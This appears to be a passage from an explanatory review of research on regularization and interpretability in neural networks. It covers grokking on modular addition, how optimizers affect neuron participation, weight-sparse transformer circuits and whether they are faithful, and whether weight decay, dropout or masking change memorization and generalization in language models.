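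Sager and colleagues trained networks with eight optimizers besides Adam, and with deep feedback control, which replaces the usual gradient with a signal from a feedback controller. All of these networks grokked and passed the checks for the Fourier algorithm, as did those trained with two artificially altered gradients. Networks trained with four other learning rules only memorized.

### Why some neurons drop out of use

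The explanation involves how Adam handles weight decay when it is a penalty in the loss. The ordinary networks used this kind of weight decay, so Adam received the sum of each neuron's gradient and its decay term.

Adam rescales the sum of the loss gradient and the decay term, so decay shrinks neurons with small gradients most, just as it does single weights. The gradient of a neuron's incoming weights also depends on its outgoing weights, so as a neuron shrinks, its gradient becomes even smaller.

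Sager and colleagues conclude that a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large compared with the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient. They tested this by rescaling the two parts separately:

| Rescaled for each neuron | Participation | Almost unused neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.606 | 84 |
| Gradient only | 0.993 | 0 |
| Decay only | 0.993 | 0 |
| Both by the same factor | 0.574 | 92 |

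The ratio of gradient to decay therefore matters, not the size of the gradient alone. The same condition applied when the competing term was the decay of a trainable gain (a number that scales a neuron's signal), but it explained only about half of the effect when that term was ε, the small constant in Adam's update rule.

Scaling gradients in groups had much less effect. Participation stayed near 0.60 when eight or more neurons shared one scaling factor, and rose only to 0.75 when two did. Of the eight other optimizers, only Nero spread the computation, with a participation of 0.986. Nero normalizes each neuron's gradient separately, and here it ran without weight decay. Participation for the other seven stayed between 0.47 and 0.61.

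With AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, participation was already 0.91 without equalized gradients. Most grokking experiments use AdamW. Whether weight decay concentrates a computation in a few neurons therefore depends heavily on how the optimizer applies it.

Sager and colleagues also counted neurons by repeatedly removing the one that the training loss depended on least, until held-out accuracy fell below 95%. The ordinary Adam networks needed 70 neurons and the AdamW networks 77, although their participation differed greatly. Networks trained with Adam and equalized gradients needed 155. In the wider networks, decaying a trainable gain for each neuron reduced the number to 18, compared with 73 after ordinary training and 171 with equalized gradients. The size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the training method, not only on the learned algorithm.

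### Robustness, pruning and transfer

Neither a concentrated nor a distributed circuit is better for every purpose:

| Test on the 256-neuron layer | Concentrated | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy while deleting 0% to 80% of neurons at random | 67% | 77% |
| The same, deleting the largest neurons first | 33% | 58% |
| Share of neurons that can go, smallest first, with accuracy still at 90% | 62% | 20% |
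| Epochs to learn subtraction after addition | 640 | 1,540 |

Distributed circuits are more robust because they depend less on any one neuron. Concentrated circuits are easier to prune because many of their neurons do almost nothing. These spare neurons also help the network learn new tasks. When Sager and colleagues removed them before training on subtraction, the concentrated networks lost about two thirds of their advantage over the distributed ones.

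Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently. A new network learned it in 1,410 epochs, and starting from a distributed addition network was no faster. Multiplication needs a different arrangement of the numbers, and both the distributed and concentrated addition networks learned it more slowly than a new network did. Both quickly learned a + b + 7, which requires changes only at the output, and the concentrated circuit had no advantage.

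Researchers can also change the form of a circuit after the network has generalized. When Sager and colleagues switched a trained network to equalized gradients, participation rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, and held-out accuracy stayed above 98%. The reverse change was much slower. After 30,000 epochs of ordinary training, participation had fallen only from 0.99 to about 0.7.

### A neuron without a single frequency

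Many neurons in trained addition networks respond mostly to one frequency, but training does not always produce such neurons. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proves this for a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on the whole addition table with cross-entropy and no weight decay.

Memana chose starting weights for which the neuron responds only to the pair 0 + 0, and for which its response lowers the logit of the correct answer. Let s be the strength of that response, and g the amount by which the output weight for 0 lies below the other output weights. Gradient descent in very small steps reduces both, but the quantity

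g² − ps² / (2(p − 1))

stays constant. If it starts above zero, s reaches zero while g is still positive. The neuron then responds to nothing, its gradients vanish, and its weights stay where they are.

In each of the neuron's three lists of weights, all the values are now equal except the one for 0. The Fourier transform of such a list has the same strength at every frequency, so each frequency's share is 2/(p − 1), which is 50% for p = 5 and 1.8% for p = 113.

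The result holds for a region of starting weights around the chosen ones, so it occurs with positive probability under random initialization. An appendix gives a second case in which the neuron stays active but memorizes the answer to just one pair.

The setting is very narrow. One neuron can't solve modular addition, so the proof doesn't cover networks that generalize or how many neurons compete and cooperate. With ordinary random weights, a neuron initially responds to about half of all pairs, so one that responds to only a single pair is rare, especially for large p. The proof also needs an activation function that is exactly zero for some inputs, and the question remains open for smooth functions such as softplus, which never reach zero. Memana points out that a theorem by Morwani and colleagues, which derives single-frequency neurons from margin maximization, assumes at least 4(p − 1)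 neurons, or 448 for p = 113.

The counterexample therefore rules out a universal law for single neurons, but it is consistent with the periodic neurons researchers find in networks that have learned to add.

### Language models with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also impose a structure that should be easier to read, rather than rely on a regularizer to produce one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code with most of the weights set to zero. After every AdamW step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. The share they kept fell gradually during training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

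This constraint limits the number of nonzero weights rather than penalizing their size. Each neuron can connect to only a few others, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and other individual channels) that could reach a loss of 0.15 with all other nodes held at their average values. That loss is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. When sparse and dense models had the same overall loss on code, the circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections.

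The first circuit they explain closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
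4. The copied signal determines which mark the model writes.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that very long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model did make these mistakes, as did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an interpretation than a tidy diagram is, because the prediction could have turned out wrong.

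### The cost in capability

At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights led to both smaller circuits and better predictions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same capability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones.

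The networks were also only partly readable, because in harder tasks some concepts were still spread over several nodes that had other functions. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained in detail, all chosen because they looked simple. Gao and colleagues could not keep the networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

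*Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of connections. Each MLP layer keeps the values of only its most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. The neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of how well a short description fits them. A moderate increase in width could make up for the performance lost to extreme sparsity, which suggests that sparse activity reduces performance much less than sparse weights do.

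Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in sparse models have a clear purpose. They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. To exclude uninformative rules, they also required that the rule apply to no more than half of the text.

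| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

In the fairest comparison, between the two models trained on stories, the sparse model had about six times as many describable weights as the dense one. Part of that gap may come from the test, because removing a single weight from a dense model usually changes very little and the test is unreliable for tiny effects. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable description, although some may need a longer rule or one that covers several weights together.

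### Small circuits that mislead

Finding a small circuit doesn't prove that the full model uses it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main comparison on three tasks in English. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but their advantage was smaller and less consistent on the third.

Drori then tested whether the search would find circuits for tasks the model does not perform. In one test, the circuit had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, where the sentence called for "he" or "she". The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. If a search can switch off enough parts of a network, the remaining parts may do something the full network never did.

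Circuits for real tasks could also be wrong. In one task, the model had to choose a pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori searched for circuits using only examples in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have been using a different method.

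Unlike Gao and colleagues, Drori set the unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which produced smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The results are evidence against this way of extracting circuits, not against training with sparse weights. Nobody has yet shown whether the sixteenfold difference would remain with a stricter search.

Whether sparsity makes a network easier to interpret also depends on how the sparsity arises. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a trained vision transformer, then trained it further to recover some of its accuracy. The remaining weights fell into clearer groups, but the circuits that recognize each kind of object did not use fewer nodes. A circuit used 15.0% of the nodes on average in the original model, and 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more in the pruned models.

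The pruned circuits had about three and nine times fewer weights, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. This could raise doubts about Gao and colleagues' result, since they also counted connections. However, Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse models on two tasks. The results probably differ because Gao and colleagues' and Drori's models had to learn their tasks with few connections, while Zhang's had already learned a way to do them before any connections were removed. The models and tasks also differ too much to be certain.

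### Are simple solutions readable ones?

Much of this work rests on the hope that a penalty favors simple solutions and that people can understand them. On a few tasks, the solution with a low penalty was also one that people could already describe. Weight decay led to the Fourier algorithm on modular addition and to a solution with six or eight neurons on Merrill and colleagues' parity task, and L1 reduced a shortest-path network to ten connections.

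But a penalty measures a property of the weights, and the property may have little to do with readability. Suppose a network stores two features in two linear channels. It can give each feature its own channel, or it can mix them:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | (0.71, 0.71) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |

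Mixing the columns of a lookup table doesn't change what the network computes if the next layer reverses the mixing. Weight decay penalizes the mixed and unmixed versions equally, while L1 and a limit on nonzero weights favor the unmixed version, which is easier to read. The Gini coefficient that Nanda and colleagues measured can't detect this mixing either, because they combined all the columns before computing it. A table can therefore be very sparse in frequencies even if none of its columns has a clear meaning. The nonlinear function in a hidden layer breaks this symmetry, so the argument applies to lookup tables and other linear parts of a network, but not to ReLU neurons.

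Using few neurons can make a network harder to interpret. If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must represent several features. When Gao and colleagues kept connections sparse but added neurons, their networks became both more capable and easier to interpret. Equalizing gradients gave Sager and colleagues' networks more active neurons, each closer to a single frequency, and Tiwari and colleagues' activation penalty had a similar effect. Individual neurons may be easier to label in a larger circuit where each has one role than in a smaller circuit where each has several.

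Sparsity makes language models less capable, which is further evidence against the hope that the best solutions are also the most readable. If they were, forcing a model to be readable should not make it worse. Some of the loss comes from hardware and training methods that suit dense networks, and better methods may reduce it. But Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

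How easy a network is to interpret also depends on what the reader knows. Networks trained on modular multiplication looked disorderly until a researcher relabeled the numbers by their exponents. The weights were just as regular before the relabeling, and no penalty on them could have shown the researcher which labels to use.

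## What carries over to language models

Most of the evidence on regularizers comes from networks trained on one small table thousands of times. Language models are trained on most of their text once or a few times. They also have to store facts, since no rule can derive a country's capital from its name. And ordinary text has no single algorithm that researchers could look for in the weights, the way they look for the Fourier algorithm.

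A lower loss is harder to interpret on text than on modular addition, where a network with almost no held-out loss must have learned the rule. On text, the loss can fall because the model reasons better, has learned more facts or is just less overconfident. Suppose there are two possible next words and the model's first choice is right 80% of the time. Its average loss is 0.93 if it always gives that choice a probability of 99%, but 0.50 if it always gives it 80%. A regularizer that only lowered the model's confidence could therefore almost halve the loss without changing any of its first choices.

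Loss on new text does not measure verbatim recall (how often a model continues a training passage word for word) or accuracy on reasoning problems.

### How much a language model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage capacity by training small transformers on random strings, which a model can only memorize. Each string had 64 tokens (the words or word pieces that a language model reads). Each token was drawn from 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, for a total of 704 bits per string. If a trained model gives a string probability q, a compression program that uses the model needs −log₂ q bits for that string. The model has stored the difference between 704 bits and that number.

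As the number of strings grew, the total stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Doubling the numerical precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Song and Ye's estimate for their small transformers was only 0.785 bits per additional parameter, so the figure depends on the set-up.

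Real text is partly predictable, so Morris and colleagues counted as memorization only the information a model stored about its training text that a reference model, trained on far more text, could not predict. When they trained models on increasing amounts of deduplicated web text, loss on new text began to fall only once the data exceeded a model's capacity, and memorization then declined. They suggest that a model with no spare capacity has to share information between texts, which leads to generalization.

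The paper calls this transition grokking, but it compares models trained on different amounts of data, so the transition is closer to a critical dataset size than to a late change within one training run. The cause may also differ, because an arithmetic network can switch from memorizing answers to using the rule while it still has spare capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Nanda and colleagues' transformer could store about 30 times as much information as its training answers contained.

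A large language model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't memorize most of its training text, with or without a regularizer. It can still memorize passages that occur many times.

A model that reproduces a training passage verbatim hasn't necessarily memorized it. When the training set was large and had no duplicates, Morris and colleagues' models completed passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen.

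### Weight decay when the data repeat

Repeating a small amount of text brings language models closer to the arithmetic experiments. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens of web text for several epochs. At 3.6 bits per parameter, their largest model could store about 25 bits per training token. With well-chosen training settings, it needed only about 5 bits to encode a token of new text, so it had enough room to memorize the whole training set.

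With the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many epochs or parameters eventually raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then tuned the decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for each size:

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
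| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

With these settings, larger models always had lower loss. The largest matched the loss that the standard method would have reached with about twice as much text. At its highest learning rate, weight decay shrank each weight by 0.32% per step, three times as much as in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment.

Kim and colleagues mainly measured loss, but accuracy also improved on three sets of fairly easy questions about science and everyday physics. Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so lower confidence can't explain this gain. The study did not test verbatim recall. In a separate experiment, they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text and tested it on math problems. Repeating the text and using smaller batches helped, but stronger weight decay did not.

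Averaging the predictions of several models lowered the loss further. The best settings for each model in the group used about half the decay and twice as many epochs as the best settings for a single model, which let each one overfit more. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, so strong decay may help a single model partly by reducing such errors.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how decay changes the cost of repetition. They trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs, and changed the decay without changing the learning rate. The simplest version of their formula for the loss is

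L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of parameters, U the number of different tokens and R the number of extra epochs. The first three terms describe the loss if every token were new. The last is the penalty for overfitting, which grows with each repetition and with the size of the model relative to its data. For a billion parameters, 250 million tokens and five extra epochs, it is 20P.

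Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the penalty from repeating data by about 70%. With a single epoch, however, there is no repetition penalty to reduce, and the stronger decay gave a higher loss at every amount of computation. The best strength therefore depends on how often the data repeat. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, stronger decay usually helped until it kept the network from fitting its data.

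Lovelace and colleagues also tested how well their models predicted text from 19 language-understanding tasks. In the only comparison where models had the same size and trained for the same number of epochs, stronger weight decay lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on web text from 23.38 to 22.93 but slightly worsened the result on the tasks. With more computation, strong decay was better on both measures. Neither measure tests verbatim recall or isolates reasoning.

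### Hiding part of the input

Random masking is a form of input noise that hides some of the tokens a model reads. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens, had seemed to cope better with repeated data than ordinary models, which predict the next token. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that weak decay explained most of the difference. With 257 million parameters and 100 million different tokens, the losses were:

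| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the small gap in the second row doesn't show that the ordinary model is better.

Masking still helped a little on top of strong decay. The researchers trained ordinary models on each text twice, once complete and once with random tokens masked, and added the two losses. This lowered the loss on new text by 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that using about 1.3 times as much text would give the same gain, though masking also takes more computation.

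In a simplified theoretical model, masking works by making the network rely less on details specific to one context. The trained models partly fit this idea, since masking often helped most in predicting a common token, such as "and" or a comma, after a rare name or garbled web text.

The largest model also did better on six of eight other measures, with a gain of 10.2 percentage points on a set of yes-or-no questions. That gain is hard to interpret, because a weak model can change its score on such questions just by saying "yes" more often. Xu and colleagues did not test verbatim recall or check whether the models reached their answers in a different way.

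### Dropout in a single pass

Dropout seems to do more harm than good when the training text doesn't repeat. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tested dropout rates from 0 to 0.3 on two kinds of language model with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Models trained without dropout had a lower loss, did better on tests of grammar and reading comprehension, and were slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training was also worse than not using it.

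The last of these tests involves some reasoning, but the researchers trained the models further on that task before testing them. None of the tests measured verbatim recall.

Liu and colleagues also tried to change individual facts in the trained models. One editing method worked better on models trained without dropout, and another worked equally well with or without it. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. This would fit the redundancy that Morcos and colleagues found in image networks, but the editing results are only indirect evidence of extra copies. The study also doesn't show whether dropout helps when text repeats many times.

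### Signs of delayed generalization

If language models grok, different skills may do so at different times. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for this in ten saved versions of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that saw most of its text about once. They studied mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge:

1. They counted a training text as memorized from the point at which its loss was low and stayed close to its final value.
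2. They gave each saved version brief training in following instructions and tested it on benchmark questions.
3. They grouped the texts by when the model had memorized them, and the questions by when its answers had become consistently correct.
4. They matched groups of texts to groups of questions on similar subjects.

In the matched groups the paper shows, accuracy rose well after the loss on the texts had leveled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later. The paper calls this local grokking.

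The evidence is weaker than it looks. A low loss doesn't prove memorization, because a model can predict an easy text it has never seen. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the loss can level off before the model has seen all the data. The sudden improvement is partly a product of the method. Each group contains questions that the model answered correctly from a certain point on, so accuracy on that group has to rise at that point. The researchers also focused on texts memorized early, which leaves more time for the model to improve later.

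OLMoE also changed internally during training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. After the loss on a group of texts had leveled off, the texts began to take more similar routes through the experts. The similarity of these routes correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy (coefficients of 0.93 to 0.98). But the correlations are based on at most ten points in one training run, and any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate.

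The model's internal processing keeps changing after the loss levels off, but this doesn't show that a rule replaces stored answers, and the experiment did not vary a regularizer. Generalization can also appear early and then disappear, the reverse of grokking. One of Barron and White's small networks solved a couple of held-out addition problems early in training but got them wrong after about 5,000 steps, though with so few test problems this could be chance.

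### Spacing out repeated text

How soon a text is repeated during training may matter as much as how often. To measure how quickly a model forgets, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens without repetition and compared its loss on earlier training text with its loss on unseen text. The advantage of having seen a text was largest about 0.15 billion tokens later and mostly disappeared after 1 to 5 billion. This "memorization window" was the same early and late in training.

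They then trained models on 0.8 billion tokens of math problems and solutions, repeated in a fixed order. Adding web text to each cycle lengthened the time before a math text returned. The test was accuracy on 500 competition problems, which is closer to reasoning than loss is:

| Tokens per cycle | Share of web text | Math epochs before accuracy peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 6% | About 30 |
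| 0.95 billion | 16% | About 125 |
| 1.6 billion | 50% | About 175 |
| 3.2 billion | 75% | About 125 to 190 |

Longer cycles delayed the decline in accuracy up to a point. But spacing can't explain the whole effect, because adding just 6% web text barely lengthened the cycle but gave much better results than math text alone. The web text itself seems to act as a regularizer. A clearer test would keep the mixture the same and change only the order of the texts.

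Zuo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They tested only one model size and one subject. Some runs improved again after their first decline, which they say may be related to grokking, but they did not investigate it. They defined memorization by loss and did not test verbatim recall.

### Removing the weights used for recall

Separating recall from reasoning inside a trained model would give better evidence than accuracy alone. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two by measuring how sharply the loss curves when the weights change.

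Reproducing a memorized passage often depends on precise weights, so the loss on that passage has high curvature in some directions. These directions differ from passage to passage, so the weights used for memorized passages should have low curvature when averaged across many texts. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest averages only 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1.

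The method works on one weight matrix W at a time:

1. It runs sample text through the model and records the inputs a to the matrix and the gradients g of the loss at its output.
2. It averages the products aaᵀ and ggᵀ over all the text. The main directions of these two averages are vⱼ and uᵢ, with strengths μⱼ and λᵢ.
3. It writes W as a sum of patterns uᵢvⱼᵀ. The average curvature of each is approximately λᵢμⱼ.
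4. It keeps the patterns with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and deletes the rest.

Merullo and colleagues edited three layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model in this way, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The edit affected tasks very differently:

| Task | Performance relative to the original model |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93% to 99% |
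| Answering questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Arithmetic and math problems | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3% to 16% |

The edit also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, dropping by 78% for the names of company heads, but hardly changed for some common kinds of fact.

Editing the model lowered its accuracy on math word problems for schoolchildren from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one case, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but got the sum wrong, giving 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260.

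Merullo and colleagues suggest that the original model may have memorized its sums, but also that precise calculation may need weights that few other tasks use. An addition circuit that handles one token in 10,000 would have low average curvature even if it followed an exact rule. The method therefore separates widely used weights from rarely used ones, so its results don't show whether the original model followed a rule or had memorized its sums.

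A different edit switched off individual weights, chosen to make the model forget a given set of passages. It did less damage to arithmetic, with accuracy on the word problems falling only to 61.0%. The model recited 6% of similar passages, but it still recited 60% of a separate set of famous quotations, compared with 16% after the curvature edit.

The same study varied weight decay, but only in image models trained with 10% wrong labels. Stronger decay generally made it easier to distinguish memorized images from correctly labeled ones by the weight patterns the model used for each. In the main image model, deleting low-curvature patterns cut the share of wrong labels the model reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. The model then gave the true label for 66.5% of the mislabeled images, up from 10.5%. This resembles Liu and Lu's addition networks, in which memorized answers hid a rule that was already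 in the weights.

### A lower loss or a different algorithm?

The pretraining experiments show that strong weight decay reduces overfitting when training text repeats. They do not show that it changes how a language model computes its answers, because they compare models by loss and benchmark scores, and a model can improve on both by learning more facts and common phrases. In single-epoch training, where there is little overfitting to prevent, weight decay raises the loss, which suggests that it does not generally push models toward rules.

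Among the studies that look inside language models, Li and colleagues tracked routes through the experts and Merullo and colleagues found weights that mattered for recall, but neither compared models trained with different regularizers. Gao and colleagues found readable circuits in language models, but they did so by forcing most weights to be zero.

A direct test would mix a task with a known rule into repeated web text. Two-step reasoning about artificial facts would suit this, because how small transformers do it has already been traced. Researchers could train models with weak and strong weight decay, choose versions with the same loss on new web text, and compare their accuracy on new combinations of facts. If the models with strong decay did better and only they had formed the two-step circuit, decay would have changed the algorithm as well as the loss. None of the studies described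 here made this comparison.
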